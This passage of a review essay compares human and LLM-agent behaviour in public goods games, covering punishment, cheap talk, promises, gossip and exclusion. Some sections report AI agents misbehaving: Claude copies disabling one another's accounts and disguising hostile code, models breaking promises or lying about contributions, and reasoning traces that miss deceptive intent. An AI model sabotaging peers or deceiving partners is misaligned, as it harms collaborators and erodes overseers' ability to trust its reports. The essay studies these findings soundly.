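| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

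Contributions fell slightly at every size. Teo compares this with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, from 3.0 to 15.2. (That is a demanding comparison, since punishment brought no benefit in some of the 16 cities.)

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones. Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents were no more likely to punish in the round after they were punished. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models also singled out high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo suggests that these models target whichever contribution stands out. The pattern changed a lot with the wording of the instructions, so it may not be a stable trait of the models.

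If the last column counts punishment points, the agents' behaviour had little to do with their incentives. Free-riding stops being profitable when each withheld token attracts more than 0.2 points. With the 32-billion model, each attracted 0.25, but the agents still contributed no more. With the 1.5-billion model, each contributed token attracted an extra 0.62 points, which took about 1.9 tokens from the contributor on top of the usual 0.6-token loss from contributing. Agents that responded to their earnings would have stopped contributing, but these still gave 10.8 tokens in the final round.

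However, the agents may not have known about the punishment. The contribution instructions that Teo prints don't mention it, and the record of past rounds lists only contributions and earnings. If the agents saw nothing more, they had no threat to respond to and would have seen a fine only as unexplained low earnings. People in the human experiments knew the punishment rules before they decided how much to give. So Teo's result is better evidence that some small models punish badly than that models in general ignore a threat.

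### AI agents as enforcers

Larger models can be too strict. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 LLM agents with 1,017 people in a game with no shared pot. An observer saw one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of their own 10 points, which ranged from 0 to 9 depending on the trial. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025.

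People punished more often when the division was more unfair, and less often when punishing cost more. The models punished much more for a 16 to 14 split than for an equal one, but their punishment changed little for worse splits. Cost also affected the models less than it affected people, although the two reasoning models were closer to people in this respect. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Asking the models to report their emotions before deciding made them punish more, so a minor change in instructions can affect how harshly an agent enforces a rule.

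This all-or-nothing approach would work badly in a public goods game. If every contribution below 20 tokens drew the same 15-token fine, a player who gave 18 would end up 10.8 tokens poorer than one who gave nothing. Anyone who tends to give slightly less than the others would then do better to give nothing. Fehr and Gächter's students avoided this problem by punishing small shortfalls lightly. But observers in Liu and colleagues' game could only take all of a player's earnings or do nothing, so the models might use smaller fines if they had the option.

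When agents act through software tools, there may be no fixed amount a punisher must give up and no fixed limit on the harm it can do. Anthropic put three copies of the same Claude model to work on one program for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised hostile code as another agent's.

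Each of these agents was following its instructions, and none was free-riding, but each misread the others' work as sabotage. An agent that punishes whatever looks like defection could start such a conflict in a group where nobody has defected, and retaliation could then keep it going, as it did among Nikiforakis's participants.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. In 120 runs per model, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Greater ability doesn't fully explain this difference, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before they reached a truce. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed their hostile code and asked a person to step in. They could not have learned from a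 single fine that their instructions conflicted.

### Punishing partners that people take for machines

People respond to the threat of punishment when they believe they are playing with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had 1,988 people play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four, with a return of 0.4. All the players were human, but the researchers told some that their three partners were machines. Any difference in giving therefore came from people's beliefs and their reactions to one another, not from how machines play.

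In some groups, players could pay 4 tokens to remove 12 from another player. In others, they could pay 4 to give another player 12, and in a third set they could do either. Losing 12 tokens exactly cancels the gain from keeping all 20, and a second punishment turns that gain into a loss.

| What players could do | How much less they gave with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
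| See only the group's result | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| See contributions, reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions with both human and machine partners, so the machine penalty remained. The researchers found no clear gap between human and machine partners only when rewards and punishments were both available. In that case, people who believed all their partners were machines gave 1.8 tokens more than with rewards or punishments alone.

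The evidence that the combination has a special effect is weaker than it looks. The last two intervals in the table overlap considerably, and the gap narrowed partly because people with human partners gave about 1 token less when they had both options, a decrease that was not statistically significant.

After seeing the data, Makovi and colleagues proposed a possible explanation. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. They stopped doing this when they could also be punished. People with human partners kept their contributions steady after being rewarded, whether or not punishment was possible.

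Players rarely punished each other. They used 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, compared with 31% to 73% of their opportunities to reward. As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the possibility of a fine seems to have mattered more than the fines themselves. But the option to punish didn't raise earnings much. The average bonus was $3.05 with punishment and $2.95 when players could only see contributions. With rewards it was $4.21, partly because each reward turned 4 tokens into 12.

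The machine penalty may not arise if a group includes other people. In groups that could neither reward nor punish, participants gave as much when told that one or two of their partners were machines as when told that all were human. A mixed group may therefore need punishment more to control a member that free-rides than to overcome the penalty. To control that member, the others have to know who it is, and participants in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues could not have worked that out.

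Every supposed machine was a person, so the experiment shows how people behave when they think machines might fine them, but not how a machine would respond to a fine from people.

### Fining an agent that ignores its payoff

A fine deters an agent only if the agent's choices depend on its earnings. In the four-player game, spending 5 tokens on punishment is enough to make free-riding a losing choice, but an agent programmed to give nothing would still give nothing after a fine of 5 tokens or 50. A fine also wouldn't change the behavior of an LLM agent that contributes from habit, or one that never learns about the fine.

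Instructions can make some models give more weight to their earnings, as happened when Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own cash mattered. Such an agent might respond to a fine it knew about in advance, but the same instruction would also make it more likely to free-ride when it expected no punishment.

The effect of fining a machine also depends on who loses the money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation between people and machines, and found that researchers differed drastically in how they set up the machine's payoff and what they told participants about it. If a machine's tokens belong to nobody, fining it makes no one poorer. If they belong to its user or the company that runs it, the fine gives that owner a reason to change the machine's instructions or replace it, though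 it would probably deter the owner much more slowly than it would deter a human player.

A fine could keep the other members giving even if it doesn't deter the defector. Suppose three players each give 20 tokens, the fourth always gives nothing, and the three contributors share the cost of fining it.

| Tokens the contributors spend in total | Each contributor ends with | The defector ends with | Group total |
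|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 29 | 96 |
| 7.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 86 |
| 12 | 20 | 8 | 68 |

If the contributors would keep giving anyway, the fine is a waste. But if they would otherwise stop, everyone would end with 20 tokens, so the contributors are better off paying for any fine that costs them less than 12 tokens in total. If they spend 7.5 tokens in total, the defector earns no more than they do. That removes two reasons to stop giving: resentment at earning less than a free-rider, and the temptation to copy a defector who is doing better than everyone else.

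The size of the fine could also affect which agents survive. If the groupmates spend a total of 5 tokens on fining the defector, it earns less than it would have by contributing, but still more than they do. An operator who keeps the highest earner in each group would therefore keep the defector. To make it earn less than they do, the groupmates have to spend more than 7.5 tokens in total.

A fine would do little to sustain contributions from members who match the group average, because the defector's contribution of zero still lowers that average. If the defector never changes, the others also have to pay to fine it every round, so expelling it once could be cheaper.

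## Does talking help a group that contains a defector?

Talking raises cooperation in human groups more than most other changes to the rules, and it usually helps groups of AI agents too. A group with one defector can still gain from talking, but a defector who promises to contribute and then gives nothing can gain far more than anyone else.

### Talk that binds nobody

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and don't bind the sender. In theory, cheap talk shouldn't change what selfish players do in a public goods game. A free-rider gains when the others give, so it has as much reason as a cooperator to promise 20 tokens, and the other players can't learn anything from the promise.

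Talking raises cooperation in experiments with people. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average increase of 1.01 standard deviations. If contributions follow a bell curve, the average person in a group that talks gives more than about 84% of people in silent groups. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which would put the average person above about 68% of people in silent groups. The written figure is the fairer comparison for AI agents because they exchange text. Talking helped more in larger groups, and whether people talked before or during the game made no significant difference.

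A larger review, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), tested nine features of social dilemmas against six decades of research and similarly found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most.

Talking may raise contributions partly by persuading pessimistic conditional cooperators that the others will give. To bring contributions close to the full amount, it must also make people willing to give more in return, because the average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment would give only 9.5 tokens even if certain that the others would give 20.

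In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tested several explanations for why talking increases cooperation. They had 334 people play a prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. In one version, partners could talk for two minutes but couldn't make promises or say anything else that their choice in the game could turn into a lie.

| Contact before choosing | Cooperated |
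|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly more than 21% |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the 56-point gain to people judging whether their partner would cooperate and acting on that judgement, and the other 26% to people's reluctance to break a promise. Promises contributed to both parts, because most people kept them, so a promise was a reliable sign of cooperation. Free talk also seems to have changed how potential defectors behaved. People who scored as selfish on a separate test cooperated much less than others when they had no contact, but that gap shrank or disappeared in the other versions.

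The silent meeting made little difference, which He and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that people cooperate because they feel closer to each other. However, ten silent seconds with a stranger would hardly make people feel they belong to a group. He and colleagues also cite several experiments in which talking only about unrelated topics had little effect on cooperation, so the content of a conversation seems to matter more than the contact. *Covenants without Swords* (Bicchieri, 2002) compares group identity with social norms as explanations for cooperation and argues for norms.

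Talk also lets a group agree on a plan, especially useful when members don't know how much they can safely take. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports that people in commons experiments who can talk reach agreements much closer to the best use of the resource, and keep to them.

### When someone breaks a promise

A promise seems to help only if the others have reason to trust the person making it. *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2024) reports an online experiment that matched pairs of participants with a third player in a repeated game with a pledge stage. The experiment varied whether the third player was trustworthy and whether the participants knew this. Only trustworthy players could raise cooperation by pledging.

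The working paper *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Soldà and Goeschl, 2023) adds that participants cooperated more with a trustworthy player if they knew the player was trustworthy, so a good reputation gave pledges their value. Participants who knew a player was untrustworthy didn't cooperate measurably less than those who met such a player without knowing.

To calculate what happens if everyone believes a liar, suppose a four-player group contains one permanent defector and three perfect matchers, who revise their expectations by the rule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated. Without talk, the matchers start by expecting contributions of 8 tokens, about what the students gave in the first round. With talk, all four players promise 20 tokens and the matchers believe them.

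| | Without talk | With believed promises |
|---|---|---|
| Each matcher gives in round 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Each matcher gives in round 5 | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| Each matcher gives in round 10 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Each matcher earns over ten rounds | 209 | 222 |
| The defector earns over ten rounds | 255 | 331 |

The promises more than double the matchers' contributions over ten rounds, but they still decline. Each matcher earns 13 tokens more than without talk, and the liar earns 76 more. The matchers gain because when all three give a token, each gets back 1.2 tokens. With two defectors, the two remaining contributors would each get back only 0.8, so they would lose from every extra token the promises persuaded them to give.

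The calculation leaves out anger at the lie. People who feel cheated might cut their contributions faster than calculated and might not believe a second promise.

### Turning communication on and off

The clearest test with AI agents is a public goods game with five players, 20 rounds and a return of 0.32 per token. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) ran it with six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and told each agent to maximise its own earnings. In groups of identical agents, an average of 59% of agents gave any tokens without communication, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages.

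Public talk helped most where agents had given little without it. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents already gave something every time, but talk raised their contributions from 10 to 20 tokens. Even when Qwen Plus could send both public and private messages, its cooperation reached only 62%, the lowest rate of the six models.

These figures are rough because Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times. They tested groups without communication in two separate experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. The six-model average varied much less, at about 63% and 59%, so the overall benefit of public talk is more convincing than the results for single models. The claim that private messages can be worse than no communication is based on Gemini's drop from 55.5% to 31.5%, which is smaller than the difference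 between its two results without communication.

Seyedin and colleagues also put different models in the same group, and concluded that a group can restrain one defector but not two. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% for all 20 rounds, although Qwen gave nothing when it was grouped with copies of itself and couldn't talk. But in groups of five different models, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points without a manager whenever Qwen was present, even in the group without Grok, the other defector. A single agent that never gives would lower the rate by 20 points. The group with Grok but not Qwen lost only half a point. So the outcome depended on which defector was present and who its partners were, not just on the number of defectors. Every mixed group could talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether talk or the cooperators' example restrained the defectors.

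Communication also seems to matter when agents draw on a shared resource. Seyedin and colleagues cite Piatti and colleagues' finding that communication was critical to sustaining the resource in GovSim. It may have helped partly by letting agents share simple calculations, since groups also lasted longer when Piatti and colleagues told each agent how much everyone could safely take.

A group may not need a conversation to cooperate. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested from a shared stock without knowing how their actions determined their earnings. Each round, they could propose a rule in a sentence or two and vote on which proposal to adopt. They could also learn from peers who had earned more, and pay to punish others. Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the learning or both,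 using three models from 2024 and 2025. Runs were capped at 50 rounds.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from peers nor vote | 16.2 |
| Learn from successful peers | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared rule | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

(The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0, assuming the same number of runs in each row.)

The vote helped much more than learning from successful peers. Learning may have weakened the shared rule, probably because the agents with the highest recent earnings were often those that had harvested most. Groups that started with selfish instructions and could vote but not learn from peers survived for 38 rounds on average. The vote didn't help every model, though. GPT-4o groups with only a vote lasted 16.7 rounds. Nobody planted a committed defector in these groups, so the experiment shows that a shared rule can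 help agents coordinate, but not that it can restrain an agent determined to ignore it.

Experiments with fewer players give similar results, though cooperation can rise for reasons other than trust. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, exchange one sentence before each of ten rounds. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in each of four games. But without messages, 92% of the Qwen 2.5 agents switched actions after every round, and they often did so even in a game where cooperating was always the most profitable choice and there was no conflict to resolve. Much of the improvement therefore came from making erratic agents more consistent.

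*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that public messages reduced war overall in a repeated conflict game. Some agents cited the growing number of peaceful rounds as a reason to keep the peace, while others used their messages to justify an attack.

### A defector that talks well

Talk is risky because a defecting agent can write the same reassuring messages as an honest one. Seyedin and colleagues found that when Qwen agents could send only public messages, 33.5% of their stated intentions didn't match what they gave.

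A lie like this is hard to trace if members see only the group's total, as ordinary members do in Seyedin and colleagues' game. Suppose five agents each promise 15 tokens and the pot receives 60. The four honest agents know that 15 tokens are missing but not who kept them, and the defector can complain along with everyone else. The defector profits from each round it goes uncaught, as long as the others keep giving.

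Deception may also have delayed detection in GovSim. The stock lasted longer when the defecting agent lied about its intentions than when it openly took all it could. This may be because the liar took less each round to stay credible, but taking less would also have given the other agents less to notice.

Checking an agent's written reasoning for deceptive plans may not help much. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public announcement they had supposedly made, then let them choose privately in one of six one-round games. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. In most of these cases, they showed little or no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They seem to have worked out the best move and ignored the announcement.

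That 56.6% overstates how often agents cheat their partners, because it includes changes that helped the group, such as catching fewer fish than announced. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time on average. More importantly, Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves instead of letting the models write them. They expect that models would also break their own promises, but Seyedin and colleagues found that most models rarely did. Across all of Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. The rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Seyedin and colleagues let agents choose their own words, had them play with the same partners again, and didn't count small discrepancies as broken promises.

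Honest agents can use the same channel to warn one another. In programming teams, early warnings greatly reduced the copying of cheats. Warning others about a free-rider is harder, because the honest agent must first identify the free-rider.

### People and AI agents in conversation

People cooperate readily with an AI they can talk to. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. When they chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI.

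GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating, even without chat, so the chat mainly changed the people's behaviour. The sessions without chat took place at a different university, which makes the size of the effect less certain. The comparison with human partners has the same problem, and those pairs also had only 40 seconds to chat, while people talking to the AI had 120.

The chats also suggest how a dishonest AI could exploit people. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. With a chat before every round, 40% of participants played in a way that fitted unconditional cooperation with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so many of these people may have been conditional cooperators who had no defection to respond to. The experiment doesn't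 show how quickly they would have stopped trusting an AI that made the same friendly promises and broke them.

People may be somewhat wary of AI-written promises. *Playing Against the Machine* cites an earlier experiment in which these promises were more frequent than human ones, but each one was less convincing, and overall trust was similar.

### When talk needs something behind it

Talk can be enough when members are willing to cooperate and lack only a plan or assurance about the others. That describes the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 and the Claude agents that went from 10 tokens to 20. Talk can also be enough with one defector, if the others keep contributing and the return is high enough for them to profit without the defector's contribution. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, four contributors who give one token each get back 1.28 each, but three get back only 0.96 each, which is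 less than they gave.

If members match what others give, talk alone only postpones the decline. They also need to see who gave what, so they can compare each promise with the contribution that followed. Visible actions also let a trustworthy member build the reputation that made pledges effective in Goeschl and Soldà's experiment. Software can easily publish each agent's promise beside its contribution, although a promise about the quality of work is harder to check than one about tokens.

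Visibility won't stop a defector that doesn't care about its reputation, so the group needs sanctions or some way to remove it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk alone, sanctions alone, and a single discussion followed by repeated chances to sanction. They argue that people sharing a resource can often make credible commitments without an outside authority. Successful groups outside the laboratory tend to combine talk with sanctions. Ostrom describes a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmer-run systems delivered more water and better harvests than government-run ones. The farmers could make their own agreements, but they also appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules, so their success can't be credited to talk alone.

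For AI agents, it's not yet clear how much sanctions add to talk. Seyedin and colleagues report that a manager with the power to punish and reward raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100% and Qwen's from zero to between 56% and 76%. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and the comparison groups could not. With talk but no manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%. Most of the improvement they attribute to enforcement could therefore have come from talk. Qwen also kept breaking promises under every kind of manager.

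## Does sorting or excluding members protect cooperators?

Separating cooperators from free-riders can protect the cooperators well, because conditional cooperators no longer see the low contributions that make them withdraw. In one human experiment, letting members vote others out raised contributions to nearly 100%. LLM agents also stop helping partners with a bad record, but only while they can recognise those partners. An AI agent can change its name far more easily than a person can.

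### What separation can gain

Suppose sixteen people play the public goods game in groups of four. Four of them always defect, and the other twelve are perfect matchers who start by giving 20 tokens. If each group has one defector, contributions decline in every group. But if all four defectors are put in one group, the matchers fill the other three and keep giving 20 tokens.

| Over ten rounds | One defector in every group | All four defectors in one group |
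|---|---|---|
| Each matcher gives | 59 | 200 |
| Each matcher earns | 212 | 320 |
| Each defector earns | 271 | 200 |
| All sixteen earn | 3,625 | 4,640 |

The defectors give nothing either way, so the whole gain comes from matchers who no longer withdraw.

Real people would gain less from sorting, because it doesn't change cooperators' habit of giving a little less than the others. A cooperator who starts at 20 tokens and then follows the average schedule of Fischbacher and Gächter's students gives 48 tokens over ten rounds in a group with a defector and 66 without one, out of a possible 200. That average leaves out the students who always gave zero.

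The timing of expulsion also matters. Perfect matchers who share a group with one defector each give only 8.9 tokens by the third round. If they expel the defector then, each sees the other two giving 8.9, so all three keep giving 8.9. Expulsion stops the decline, but the group needs a fresh start, or some other reason for optimism, to return to giving 20.

Expulsion may not immediately make the remaining members richer either. Three full contributors who get back 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot earn 24 each whether or not the free-rider stays. They gain at once only if a smaller group means a larger share for each member, as it would with a lake. If the multiplied pot were split among three people instead of four, each would earn 32.

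### Grouping people by what they give

Experimenters can sort people by how cooperative they are after a single round. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, found that a person's first contribution is a useful measure of their cooperativeness, and that groups of people who gave a lot at first sustained cooperation better than randomly formed groups. The measure is imperfect because a conditional cooperator who expects little from strangers would give little at first and be grouped with the free-riders.

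People can also do the sorting themselves. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) let participants rank one another as future partners and periodically formed new groups from the rankings. High contributors ended up together and kept cooperating, and both contributions and earnings were higher than in fixed groups. Selfish players also had a reason to contribute, since that was how to get into a group of cooperators. That reason was gone in the last round, when no more groups would be formed, so comparing behavior in the middle and at the end of the game helped to distinguish selfish players from cooperators. From this comparison, Page and colleagues judge that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money.

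Partner choice protects cooperators only if they can refuse free-riders or punish them. In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, anyone could join any group, and little cooperation survived because cooperators couldn't keep free-riders out. Gürerk's punishing group also admitted anyone, but its members could fine free-riders. The shape of a fixed network, where people can't drop a neighbour who defects, doesn't seem to help either. A human experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues later repeated with AI agents found similar levels of cooperation on differently shaped networks, although theory predicted more cooperation where some members had many more neighbours than others.

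Putting all the cooperators together isn't always best for everybody. In an experiment Putterman reports, efficiency rose significantly when less cooperative people shared a group with people inclined to punish free-riding, as long as the group excluded anyone prone to retaliate against cooperators. Punishers have little to do in a group of pure cooperators, while the people they could have influenced contribute nothing in another group.

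### Voting members out

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) provides the clearest human evidence on expulsion. Sixteen students played in one group for 15 rounds. Each received 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar contributed returned 0.2 dollars to every member. After each round except the last, everyone saw what each member had contributed and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where members received only 5 dollars a round and could not vote. Each successful vote cost the voter 0.25 dollars.

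| Version | Share contributed in round 1 | Share contributed later | Players expelled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Under 20% in the last seven rounds | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90% to 94% up to round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

The percentages for the expulsion games cover only the players still in the main group, so removing low contributors raises the percentages. But that accounts for only part of the difference. Of the 52 students who played both with and without expulsion and were never voted out, 51 gave more when expulsion was possible, and the other gave everything in both games.

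The threat of expulsion was severe. If 14 members remain and all give 10 dollars, each earns 28 dollars a round. A member who keeps the money instead earns 36 dollars that round, but only about 5 dollars a round once expelled. Players treated votes against them as warnings, and the more votes they received, the more they gave in the next round. Most expelled players had given something in their last round in the group, just over 6 dollars on average, so groups were often removing their lowest contributors rather than people who gave nothing.

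The expelled players did badly. In the second group, a contribution raised the group's total earnings only if there were more than five members. The group never got that large, and most members soon contributed nothing. Even so, average earnings across all sixteen players were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

In the last round, when nobody could vote any more, contributions fell sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that members had contributed mainly out of fear of expulsion, and that this threat had kept them from learning to trust one another. They contrast this with groups that talked or consisted of high contributors, where contributions fell less at the end. Expulsion therefore works best where members don't know which round will be their last together. It might also raise contributions less when votes are rarer. *Cooperation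 limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes 15-round games with a single expulsion vote, after round 5. Adding a second vote after round 10, on whether to punish the remaining members, raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

Selfish voters would never have expelled anyone, because voting cost money. The threat of expulsion was credible only because some people would pay to expel a free-rider, or because others believed they would.

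### Gossip and exclusion

Members of a stable group can watch each other, but when groups reshuffle, a free-rider's new partners need information from the old ones. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) describes a human experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz that tested this with 216 people. They played in groups of four, with 10 points each and a return of 0.5, and met different partners every round. In one version, they could send an anonymous note about a current partner to that person's next group. In another, the next group could also act on the notes by voting to exclude someone from a round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded player earned nothing that round.

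A lone free-rider in this game earns 25 points instead of 20. If free-riding leads to exclusion from a 20-point round more than one time in four, the free-rider loses more on average than the 5-point gain. Gossip alone raised contributions, but they still declined over the rounds. Contributions were highest, and kept rising, when gossip was combined with exclusion.

Cross and colleagues then ran the same game with agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agents with a personality and a prompt to think about what kind of people their partners were gave more when gossip was possible. Adding exclusion made no significant difference, because contributions were already rising with gossip alone. Exclusion made a difference only after the researchers had the agents also ask themselves which strategy would maximise their long-term earnings. Contributions then fell in the basic game, stayed flat with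 gossip and rose with exclusion.

This suggests that exclusion matters most for agents that would otherwise free-ride. Cross and colleagues kept changing the agents until they reproduced the human pattern, so the match isn't independent evidence that AI agents behave like people. The final version still didn't reproduce the decline under gossip. When the agents reflected on their emotions instead of their strategy, they gave more with gossip alone than with exclusion added. Letting the agents talk before each round raised contributions by another 7%.

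### Reputation among AI agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip in a donation game, where one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair met twice, so agents could not repay favours directly. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and it could then post a public message about it, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent had instructions to pursue its own long-term interest.

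A selfish donor should give only if a good name will bring enough help later. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can support cooperation in an endless game if

> weight on the next round's earnings ≥ cost of giving / benefit to the recipient

The weight in most of their tests was 0.99, so the condition held easily. But universal defection also remains stable, because an agent has no reason to earn a good reputation if it expects nobody to reward one. The table shows how often agents chose to help.

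| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times. The margins of error for Qwen and Gemini are so wide that cooperation probably took hold in some runs and failed in others. The scores also imply that each agent had only four chances to give, so "endless" refers only to what the agents believed about the game's length.

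When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. The researchers then added two defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. A donor can also refuse one recipient and go on helping the rest, which contributors to a shared pot can't do.

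An agent that hears about a refusal still has to judge whether it was selfish or deserved. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had not agreed what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even when they had. In related theoretical work summarised in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues found that otherwise stable rules for judging others can break down when observers hold private, unreliable and differing information.

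Reputation is also less effective when agents know which round is the last. In that case, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible. Similarly, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. An agent created for a single task and then shut down gains little from a good reputation, unless that reputation belongs to someone who will still be around.

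In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents could gossip and cut ties. Each agent kept a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for every partner, and decided after each encounter or piece of gossip whether to stay connected. Agents with good reputations formed lasting clusters and isolated the exploitative ones, while cooperation collapsed in groups without the reputation system. Zhu and colleagues object that these populations included altruistic agents from the start, which makes the result weaker evidence about selfish ones. Unlike people, the agents in Ren and colleagues' study preferred to share positive gossip, so a group of them might be slow to learn about a defector.

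Horibe and Toyokawa's *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* cites earlier research in which cooperation evolved among Claude agents but not among Gemini or GPT-4o agents.

### Who leaves, the defector or the victim?

Exclusion is precise only if agents blame the right member. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested this with fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. In a typical test, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds, then each divided 10 points among itself and two others.

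When the record showed that a groupmate had been caught cheating, agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheater nothing. This was close to ideal exclusion, because they treated the rest of the group almost exactly as before.

The result was very different when two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds and the others went along. On 12 of the 15 models, the victim then gave far less to members who had taken no part, and agents mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points. On 14 models, at least 92% of victims paid 3 points to move to another group. This sorting removed the cooperator from the group instead of the defectors.

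The rest of the group could prevent much of this by publicly reprimanding the culprits. Chen compared a reprimand with an apology from the culprits and with the return of the points. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the victim's preference for its own group was later 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the culprits nothing. If the group instead excused the cheating, agents of three models mostly stopped paying to disown the cheater. Whether agents shun a defector can therefore depend on what they see the others do.

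### When a member can change its name

All of these arrangements depend on members being able to see what each one did and recognise that member later. In Chen's experiment, with group labels hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gave a partner from their own group 6.6 points more than a partner from the other group. The difference fell to 0.1 points when the same two partners appeared under new names, because the agents could not connect the new names with the record. The preference also vanished for this reason on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

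A visible label solves that problem but can also protect defectors. With labels showing, new names made no difference on 11 of the 15 models, so a stranger could benefit from the good behaviour of others with the same label. When the label conflicted with an individual's record, the four smallest models followed the label, so a defector in a well-regarded group would be fairly safe among them.

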